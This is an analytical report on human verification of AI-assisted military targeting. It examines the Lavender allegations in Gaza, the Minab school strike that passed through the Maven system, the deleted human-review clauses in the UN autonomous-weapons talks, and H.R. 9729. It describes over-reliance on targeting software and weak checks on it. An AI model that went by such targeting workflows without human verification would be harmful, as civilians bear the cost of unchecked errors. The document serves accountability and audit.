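Great Reporter describes a later investigation that found an order of 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to approve strikes on low-ranking fighters even when as many as 20 civilians might die. The IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds. In its January 2025 reply to the New York Times, it said that higher estimates of civilian harm require approval at a higher level and that each commander must still assess proportionality. The thresholds therefore resemble the American cutoff value, and the remaining dispute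 is whether commanders made those individual assessments.

*NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 with 24 anonymous interviewees. The Times of Israel criticized the film for not stating most interviewees' military roles, for inaccurate subtitles and for not seeking the army's response before release. But the newspaper inferred from one person's answers that the interviewee had probably been a developer of the system. Abraham says in The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026) that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the filmmakers verified the interviewees' identities and the cases they discussed.

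The film adds testimony but does not fully corroborate the 2024 article, because Abraham was responsible for both. Much of the scholarship also depends on his reporting. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) conclude that the use of Lavender systematically violated the law. They say their research relies on journalism with anonymous sources. They find the accounts technically plausible, but that doesn't establish that officers skipped the required checks.

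The IDF published a ten-page response on 1 October. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* reports the IDF's argument that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages and did not see how others planned and approved strikes. This is a fair point about proportionality, since a planner might later have rejected a strike or chosen a smaller bomb. The argument is weaker on identification, because the IDF itself assigns that task to intelligence officers. According to Great Reporter, the film-makers say some of their sources took part in final authorizations.

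Casualty figures do not settle the matter either. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) reports on a joint investigation by Abraham and others of a classified Israeli database. The Times of Israel cites senior IDF officials who estimated two to three civilian deaths for each militant, which would make civilians 67% to 75% of the dead. Both totals include relatives and neighbors killed beside a correctly identified militant, so an army could produce such figures by bombing full houses even if it never mistook a civilian for a militant.

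AP's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in Gaza. They cover the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family and the killing of 15 paramedics, but not the approval of names from Lavender. The military said it had completed reviews of 150 incidents. Two months later, The Irish Times' *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ordered officials to identify the film's interviewees and prosecute them. The threat of prosecution gives officers who could describe the approval step a strong reason not to do so under their own names.

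### What would settle the dispute

An outside reviewer would first need the directives in force on each day of October and November 2023, and any order exempting junior suspects. Such an order would largely confirm the officers' account of the rules. If there was none, the reviewer would still have to find out whether analysts followed the procedure.

The reviewer might be able to answer that from the system's logs, if they show which files an analyst opened before approving a name. If officers checked only for sex, almost everyone they rejected would be a woman. If analysts did what the IDF describes, they would also have rejected men, such as a police officer, a militant's cousin or someone who merely shared a militant's name, and their notes should give the reasons. The reviewer could check a few hundred randomly chosen approval decisions against these two patterns without publishing any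 intelligence.

To check the 90% figure, a reviewer would need the list of people in the sample, the threshold on that day, the definition of a Hamas operative and the information that the checkers used. The reviewer would also need records of who died in each strike and how the army identified them afterwards. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, a summary of +972's work by a Turkish state broadcaster that is openly hostile to Israel, says the army automatically recorded as a terrorist anyone killed after the software had marked them. If that is true, the records cannot reveal the software's mistakes, and investigators would have to identify the dead by other means.

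None of this material is public. The Claims Commission that judged the bombing of Mekele could count the absence of evidence against Eritrea, but journalists and scholars can only point out that the Lavender material is missing.

### Would "an analyst must independently verify" have been met?

On the officers' account, the approval did not comply under any reasonable reading, because nobody verified that the man was a militant. The file might still appear to comply, because it would contain an analyst's approval and two pieces of information, the Lavender score and the male voice. The score would therefore not be the "sole basis" for the target, and an auditor who checked only for a signature and a second item would pass the file.

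If, as the IDF says, the analyst examined the intelligence and reached a separate conclusion, the check satisfied the rule as written. Whether it was also independent of the software's data depends on what the analyst consulted. The IDF's clearest explanation of independent examination is for Habsora ("the Gospel"), a related tool that suggests buildings as targets. It says the analyst considers the sources behind the suggestion, and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". This wording allows an analyst to confirm a suggestion using the same material that produced it.

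If a militant gives his phone to his brother and the software attributes the brother's calls and movements to the militant, an analyst who reads the phone's records for an hour may make the same mistake. The officer who approves the analyst's work would probably repeat it if the file held only those records. Both would have followed the procedure as the IDF describes it. A recording of the militant's voice or a recent sighting of him elsewhere could expose the error, but the published rules do not require either.

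## The school strike at Minab: what can be reconstructed afterwards

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and about 260 pupils were there, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

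Outsiders can trace much of the mistake at Minab, but they cannot settle what part software played in it. They have a decade of satellite images of the school building, and officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation have described it to reporters. In Gaza, by contrast, outsiders have officers' testimony but no file on any particular person who was targeted.

Nobody has published a final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, a figure that has circulated both as the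 total and as the number of children alone. Iranian authorities later told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objects that every such figure comes from the regime. Human Rights Watch (2026), however, matched some names on lists of the dead with body bags and caskets.

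### How the school came to be on the target list

The school building was once part of the Guard's compound. Kumar (2026) reports in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that Human Rights Watch researchers found in satellite images that a wall went up between the two in 2016. Amnesty International dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images show brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

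According to the New York Times, as summarized by Human Rights Watch, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An American analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting.

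In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list, and the Minab site was still classified as a Guard facility. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

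Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact, ruling out both a stray missile and damage from the attack on the compound. The missiles hit where they were aimed, but the target had been misidentified, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The mission also concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is missing from the American officials' account. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different checks. A recent image would have exposed the old classification, whereas confirming that a commander was there requires a sighting from that day or close to it.

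Under the Law of War Manual, the presumption of protection gives way to information indicating a military target. An officer who read only the old database entry could argue that the entry was such information. The argument's weakness is that much better information was within reach. The 2019 note was in an American system, the school had a public website, and Reuters found years of online activity about it. Britain and the ICRC consider the information a commander could reasonably have obtained as well as the information the commander already had.

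The best defense for not checking each target is a shortage of time, but that shortage was partly the attackers' own doing, because these were mostly planned attacks on a date they had chosen. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare one target with a recent image and a public map, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. Some targets would need far longer, and an image alone cannot show what goes on inside a warehouse. But a ten-minute look at this site would probably have been enough to make someone stop.

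### What is known about the software's part

American forces used AI widely in this war. Sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and that "AI is not making lethal decisions."

There is less evidence about the school itself, and it came later. In March the New York Times reported that this attack had not necessarily involved Maven's Claude-based functions, and Marta Bo, the researcher interviewed by the Asser Institute, concluded that human error was the key factor. In May it was still unclear whether AI had played any role. In September officials told Bloomberg that the site had passed through Maven. They also said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours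 to minutes, and that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on its AI.

None of this shows that an AI model chose the school. Maven also displays data and coordinates work between offices, so a target can pass through it without any model having judged it. The published facts fit at least three different histories:

- Maven stored and displayed the old entry, and staff picked the site themselves.
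- Maven ranked the site highly because the entry described a Guard naval facility.
- Maven combined the entry with other data in a way that hid its age, which staff would otherwise have noticed.

There is no report that recognition software analyzed a current image of the school and labeled it a barracks. The wrong label predated the software's involvement, and people had either assigned it or left it in place.

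The most specific finding about Maven is that some personnel expected the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, but no warning came. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was unclear why personnel expected this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and denied that anything pointed to a fault in its software. If the officials are right, people may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the data had passed a check that the software was not performing. This differs from the experiments on automation bias, in which people accepted a wrong answer that the machine gave them.

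### Human error, or a wider duty to verify?

The preliminary inquiry reportedly cleared the technology of blame and attributed the strike to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime." Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues that this description focuses too narrowly on the final decision.

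Gbele starts from the settled rule that a commander who attacks from a distance, and so has to rely on intelligence from others, must assess how reliable it is. She reasons that if software now filters, ranks and presents that intelligence, assessing the intelligence's reliability includes assessing the software. She warns that software can spread an old error quickly through the whole process, and that its users may trust it too readily or be unable to see how it reached a result. Having a person approve the strike does not satisfy Article 57 if opaque or poorly tested software shaped what that person saw.

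Defenders of the human-error view have a good reply, that the same mistake could have happened without the software. Planners working from a printed list would have had the same Defense Intelligence Agency entry and the same coordinates. The Belgrade mistake happened without any AI. The part of Gbele's argument that fits Minab best, the age of the data, doesn't depend on AI either, because attackers already have to keep their information up to date.

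But the reply depends on the assumption that people would have checked just as little without the software, and the officials' account gives some reason to doubt that. A planner who spends hours assembling a list by hand has more chances to notice a date, and a planner who believes that Maven checks for outdated entries has a reason not to check for them. Neither effect is proven here, but an investigator could test the second by asking staff what they thought Maven checked and comparing their answers with its specification.

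Minab therefore supports a narrower duty than the one Gbele proposes. Before relying on targeting software, a headquarters should establish which checks the software performs and assign the others to named people. An auditor could compare that list with the log. Commanders may also need to verify a model's accuracy, but this strike is weak evidence for that duty, because no one has shown that a model was inaccurate.

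An officer approving targets on the eve of a war cannot examine the software behind them. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites commentators who argue that the obligation to obtain information extends up the chain of command, since senior commanders can do things that junior ones cannot. On that reasoning, the people who adopted Maven and set it up have a duty to know what it does.

Bo goes further, saying that platforms of this kind let planners choose their datasets and include functions that flag how recent the data are, and that using old data without those functions would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Whether this applies to Minab depends on which functions Maven had in February. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added functions after the strike that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have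 missed, and these have already caught some anomalies. An auditor should ask who left the function unused if Maven could already flag old data before the strike, or who was supposed to check the dates if it could not.

### The review that nobody had to do

A separate team might have caught the mistake. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation and response teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, estimated who would be there and proposed ways to attack that were less dangerous to civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025.

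Hegseth had polled top commanders about the cuts that year, and all of them wanted to keep the civilian protection program intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). He cut several teams by roughly 90% anyway, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. In 2023 Congress required the Pentagon to maintain a center for civilian protection. Members of Congress have warned that the administration may be violating the law, according to *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026). By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the program.

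No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so an inspector working from a list of required steps would find nothing missing.

This review came closer to an independent check than a second signature does. Its staff looked for civilians near a target, which led them to different sources from those a targeting analyst uses to confirm that the target is military. Anyone mapping civilian life in Minab would look for schools, and this one was easy to find, but the officials could not say whether a review would have led to a warning. A single remaining staff member could not have reviewed 1,000 targets in any depth.

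### Two investigations and two meanings of "willful"

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry in March, led by a general from outside Centcom. It falls under Army Regulation 15-6, which provides for fact-finding and recommendations. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

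For several months, officials described the report as all but complete. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had not appeared by early December. The House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete, and in October the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

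The UN mission was the first to report, and on 17 September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (2026), an article by Kyle Anzalone, quotes the mission's finding that the failure to verify went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness." The State Department gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense."

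Reasonable grounds are a much lower standard than proof at a trial, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's file. Its conclusion on recklessness requires that someone was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The 2019 note shows that one analyst knew the site had changed, but no one has shown that the note reached the planners. Whether they were reckless could depend on what they saw on the screen. A planner who read that nobody had reviewed the entry for ten years and went ahead took a known risk. If the screen gave no date, the planner may only have been careless, and the greater fault may lie with whoever designed the display or supplied the entry.

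An American inquiry could accept all of the mission's facts and still find no war crime. Kumar explains that many international lawyers and tribunals treat recklessness as willful, while the US military generally reserves the term for deliberate acts. After American forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not call the attack a war crime, because it was unintentional. The Pentagon's report may therefore explain how the mistake happened without addressing criminal responsibility.

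### The records an auditor would need

A reviewer would need about eight records to establish whether anyone verified the school as a target. Officials have confirmed that some exist. Others probably exist inside the Pentagon, but no one has described them publicly.

| Record | What it would settle | What has come out about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Image, with its date | Whether planners could have seen the wall and the playground | Commercial images show both; the date of the image that planners used is not public |
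| Database entry, with its last review | How old the classification was, and who left it standing | The entry exists and was wrong; its review history is not public |
| Notes that contradict the entry | Whether the government already held the right answer | The analyst's note of 2019 exists, in an unconnected system |
| Software version and settings | What Maven could flag on that day | Nothing public; Palantir has since added functions |
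| Recommendation, with its reasons | Whether software or staff put the site forward | The site was among the recommended first-day targets; no reasons are public |
| Reviewers, with times | Who looked at the target, and for how long | Investigators have interviewed participants; no civilian-harm staff took part |
| Sources consulted | Whether anyone looked beyond the database | Not public |
| No-strike list check | Whether anyone compared the target with the list of protected sites | Not public, nor whether the school was on the list |

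The row on sources can be checked against agency records. According to the New York Times, when target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency are out of date, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, and to reassess the target. A request for new images would leave a record at both agencies. If neither has one, the check very probably did not take place.

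American forces draw up a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places before a campaign. Kumar describes three possibilities. If the school was on the list, investigators have to find out why nobody checked the target against it. If it was missing, they have to explain how the compilers overlooked a school with a public website. If Centcom had no list for Minab at all, attacking the town on a school day may itself have been reckless. Each possibility would point to a different person's failure, and a dated copy of the list would rule out at least one.

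The software records are the most likely never to have existed. When the US government was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The department may have had no log that distinguished an AI suggestion from an analyst's own choice, or it may have had logs that nobody could link to a particular strike. Either way, the assurance that humans make the decisions cannot be tested, because it could be true of every strike in Iraq without establishing what the humans were shown.

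The gap is probably smaller for Minab, since officials were able to say that the site went through Maven. To find out what Maven contributed, investigators would have to rerun the target through the version Centcom was using on 28 February, with that day's settings and data. They could then change the classification from "military" to "school" and see whether the site still came out as a recommended target. They could also add the analyst's note and see whether anything on the screen changed. Today's Maven would not work for this, because Palantir has since altered it and someone may have corrected the school's entry.

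## The UN negotiating text on autonomous weapons: a human review clause written and removed

Until September 2026, a draft UN text on autonomous weapons included the idea of obliging armed forces to use only weapons whose choice of targets they can trace afterwards. Negotiators in Geneva removed it that month, at the end of a three-year process. The Washington Post later reported that they had also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI. The published accounts only paraphrase this clause, and whether an auditor could have used it depends on its exact wording.

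### Consensus among 128 governments

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans or restricts particular weapons that its parties consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its protocols include the landmine rules that define "feasible". The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a sentence that all the others accept.

In 2023 the parties asked their expert group on autonomous weapons to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would become a treaty or only guidelines. The group met for ten days in each of the next three years, and its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text. The United Nations has published automatic transcripts of much of the final debate as *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging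 Technologies* (2026). They contain small errors, so quotations from speakers are approximate.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), meaning weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender and Maven fall outside this definition because they propose targets and people decide on the strikes. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the talks how the definition treats groups of targets. A weapon apparently falls outside the text if officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, but the text applies if they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it works out which objects belong to that category.

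### How the wording changed

| | Drafts up to May 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 7 July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The same phrase | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| "Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Included | Absent | The four requirements return | Removed |
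| Limits on target types, duration and area | Included | Included, with the number of engagements | Included, with the number of engagements | Measures of control remain; these limits are not among the reported deletions |

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was originally in a part of the draft that restated existing law. In December 2025 the chair moved it to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. If human control is part of existing law, every state is already bound by it, whereas a new rule would bind only the states that accept it. Israel rejected both readings in the last session and described human judgment and control as a possible way to comply with existing rules.

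The later change in word order came from a related dispute. Israel objected that "human judgment and control", read as one concept, suggests that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. It supported the chair's alternative, "control and human judgment". Pakistan replied that leaving "human" off "control" could suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway preferred the old order but was willing to accept the new one if the rest of the package made the human role clear.

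The four requirements in the middle row of the table matter more to an auditor. Human Rights Watch quotes an earlier draft that would have required states to ensure that the weapons' effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Each requirement needs its own test. Software that labels every armored ambulance a troop carrier is predictable but not reliable. A weapon that stores its images and labels is traceable, though nobody may be able to explain why it assigned a particular label. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia told the group that part of the difficulty was the use of terms with separate technical meanings.

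"Adequately" sets no accuracy figure, so an inspector could not have failed a weapon for being right only 90% of the time. But a developer would have had to produce some test results and explain why they were adequate. That would have been useful for the radar networks that Liu and colleagues studied, because their accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar ground. Similarly, "traceable" would have required a force to keep some records, since one that kept none could hardly have claimed to meet it.

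The limits on scale, like those in the ICRC's treaty proposals, are even easier to check against a log. The December draft also limited the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. The chair's suggestions of August 2026 dropped this limit on the ground that "scale" already covered it. Norway and Nigeria wanted it back. Norway said that capping the number of engagements before some kind of reauthorization was a very practical way to keep a weapon's effects in line with what its commander intended.

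A hypothetical example supports Norway's position. If one in ten of a weapon's labels is false and it is authorized to make 40 attacks, it will hit about four wrong objects before anyone has to renew its authorization. If it is authorized to make only five at a time, it will hit an average of one wrong object for every two authorizations, and whoever renews the authorization has a chance to notice. The cap helps only if that person examines the results of the earlier attacks, which no draft required.

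One useful limit disappeared before the final session. The May 2025 draft restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December draft has the looser phrase "military objects", and the July 2026 draft contains no such limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored because other targets, such as a bus that has carried soldiers, may be in civilian use again by the time of the strike. The limit would have kept these weapons away from the targets whose labels are the weakest evidence of military status, and a reviewer could have checked it by reading the list of target types loaded into the weapon.

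### What did the deleted review clause say?

The Washington Post based its account on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed. IANS, an Indian news agency that summarized the story, says American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The revisions removed a provision that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian retelling that also draws on a Ukrainian newspaper, limits the provision to "certain" military targets. Neither IANS nor Fakti quotes the clause or explains which targets it covered.

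The narrower version is more believable. A rule that a person must approve every target would have banned the autonomous use that defines these weapons. On 3 September the American delegate told the group that the main work left was a "technical exercise" on how the draft stated the law, according to the United Nations transcript. He is unlikely to have described the draft that way if it required human approval of every target.

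The best match in the public record is a clause on legal assessment. Under the December draft, states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular for the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Delegates were still arguing over a version of this clause in the final week. Someone could fairly summarize it as human review of what the AI identifies, although an officer could satisfy it before launch without seeing any particular target. The match remains a guess, because negotiators may have written and deleted another sentence in private.

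Several governments had already asked in open session to shorten this clause. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel wanted to keep only the part on the chain of command. China proposed to delete everything after "in particular", which included the identification function. The United States instead proposed a separate measure, "assessments of the anticipated effects" of using the weapon, including expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects.

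The American wording would have been easier to audit, because an estimate of expected harm can be recorded on a worksheet. But it no longer mentions identification, which the Joint Chiefs' method for predicting collateral damage also leaves out.

### A determination before launch, or a way to stop the weapon

Another disputed sentence came close to a duty to verify. The chair's August suggestions allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with humanitarian law. An auditor could have asked for that determination, including who made it and when.

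Israel objected that the sentence might require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not require. Pakistan feared instead that a state could meet the whole requirement by making the determination in good faith, whatever the weapon then did. Norway pointed out that a decision before activation is not always enough, because Article 57 requires constant care and therefore reassessment when circumstances change.

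Ireland proposed instead that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this seemed to require constant control, which is impossible when an air-defense system has seconds to stop an incoming missile. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway did not think the proposal required constant control, only that when the law requires a judgment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

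The Pakistani delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The distinction matters for an audit because judging care requires an investigator to reconstruct what a commander knew and thought, while a tester can judge capacity by sending the abort command at the weapon's full range and seeing whether the weapon aborts. The United States offered a softer version, under which states would take measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. That wording would bring back the difficulty of showing afterwards what was feasible.

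Belgium noticed a smaller gap of the same kind. Under one measure, a weapon could not substantially change its mission parameters unless a human executed or authorized the change. As the clause stood, that human could be an employee of the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the clause to require a person operating the system, because "a human" did not specify who should check.

### Why not spell it out?

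The United States argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that guidelines are more suitable than a treaty. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, a Reuters report from the last day, says Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. Diplomats told her that Washington had hardened its stance over the previous six months and had formally approached at least six countries for support. A few days later, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, argued that these weapons can reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

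Detailed rules also worried governments that supported the draft. Australia could not accept wording that required the listed measures in all circumstances. China thought limits on duration and area were too restrictive, since different battles call for different methods. The American delegation said three measures are always necessary when a state uses such a weapon in an attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It said others, such as intervening during the operation, are sometimes not feasible.

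The ICRC told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, only control over its effects in a particular attack. But it insisted that every listed measure is required, even if the details vary. It also noted that the draft set no maximum area or time.

That reply answers the claim that detailed rules cannot fit every weapon, at least for limits on scale. Each force could write down its own limit in advance and still comply with the same clause. The American objection is stronger for human intervention, because some weapons have no working communications link once they are in flight.

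Human Rights Watch and many governments also wanted the details because, without them, each state could decide for itself what control means. Austria warned that this would produce "a myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" turn safeguards into options. The ICRC instead treated the word "can" as proof that the measures were already a minimum. The United States also found "can" too weak, because the rules on attack require people to limit a weapon's effects as necessary, not merely to be able to.

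### The text that governments adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday, 4 September, though the session ran into the early hours of Saturday after the chair recommended that delegates "stop the clock". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to the chair's summary, the report contains a definition of the weapons, prohibitions drawn from humanitarian law, a requirement of control and human judgment with measures for exercising them, and measures on accountability.

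Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, to ethical considerations, or to the design and development of the weapons. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It does not mention the removal of a human review clause, so the evidence for that deletion remains the Post's reporting.

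The adopted text also requires less understanding than the December draft, under which states should ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limits and effects "are understood". By 3 September the chair had changed this so that they can be understood, on the reasonable ground that an understanding is difficult to ensure. Under the new wording, however, an auditor would examine the manual rather than what the operator understood, so a force could comply by issuing clear instructions that the officer on duty had never read.

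A few hours before adoption, Turkey stated for the record that, in its understanding, "control and human judgment" did not create a legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control. On that reading, the phrase adds nothing to the duty in Article 57 to do "everything feasible to verify" a target.

The July 2026 draft was the strongest for verification because it combined the human legal assessment with limits on scale and the four requirements that were later removed.

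| Audit question | Draft of 7 July 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | A human within a responsible chain of command | Human beings, who exercise control and judgment; no reported duty to review a target that the software has identified |
| What do they check? | Legal obligations, with attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets | That the use of the weapon complies with humanitarian law |
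| Against what information? | None specified for a particular target; tests in realistic and varied conditions | Anticipated effects, which people must be able to understand |
| To what certainty? | "Adequately" predictable and reliable, with no figure | No level |
| What record proves it? | Traceability, with no list of records | No traceability; general measures on accountability |

Even the July draft would have left a check of a particular target largely to the state that carried it out. Its advantage was that an inspector could have asked for test results and a way to trace each engagement, and treated a refusal as a failure to comply with the text.

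### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its members, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, while Austria argued that another mandate limited to discussion would solve nothing.

The convention's review conference began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted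 that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

The legal form of the result will determine what an auditor can do with it. A protocol would bind the states that join it, and a court, or a commission like the one that judged the Mekele bombing, could apply it to them. Voluntary guidelines would help an auditor only where an armed force had copied them into its own orders. Either way, the United States and Russia can keep out the words they removed in September as long as the group works by consensus.

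## Laws that define the check: H.R. 9729 in Congress and the EU's two-person rule

A legislature can pass a law by majority and bind its own armed forces, whereas the diplomats in Geneva needed 128 governments to agree on every sentence. In the summer of 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills on military AI, one of which would require a person to check every target against information that did not come entirely from AI. The European Union already has a law on checking a machine's identifications, but it applies to identifying people's faces and excludes the military. The American clause defines the check by where the information comes from, while the European law defines it by how many people carry it out.

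### What H.R. 9729 would require

H.R. 9729 is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on July 16, 2026, with two other Democrats and one Republican. It would instruct the secretary of defense to set up procedures that:

- name the commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system";
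- ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces decide to use such a system to kill;
- ensure, for five years after enactment, that a commander or operator verifies each target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

The last of these is more specific than anything in Directive 3000.09, which would stay in force alongside it. An inspector could check the file on a strike for the other item of information. If the file held only the software's label, the inspector would have good reason to think the unit had broken the law. How much more the clause would achieve depends on a few words in its text.

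### "Not exclusively" and "secondary"

The words "not exclusively" rule out only information that AI produced entirely. If a language model writes a five-page intelligence summary and an analyst adds one paragraph, the summary is no longer exclusively the work of AI. A drone photograph that a neural network has sharpened would also pass, since a camera took it.

The image that the software examined also qualifies. If software labels a vehicle in a drone video as a troop carrier, an operator who watches the same video is using data that no AI generated. This can be a useful check. The sonar operators whom Smith and colleagues tested caught about three-quarters of the software's false cues by examining the data themselves. But an operator watching the video cannot learn anything the camera did not record, such as who is inside the vehicle.

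The phrase about AI is also grammatically ambiguous, because it may describe both the "secondary source" and the "data", or only the "data". On the narrower reading, a second AI model would count as a secondary source. The U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted similar wording both ways. It applied a closing phrase only to the last item in a list in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), but to everything before it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The purpose of H.R. 9729 favors the broader reading, but its sponsors could remove the doubt by adding two commas.

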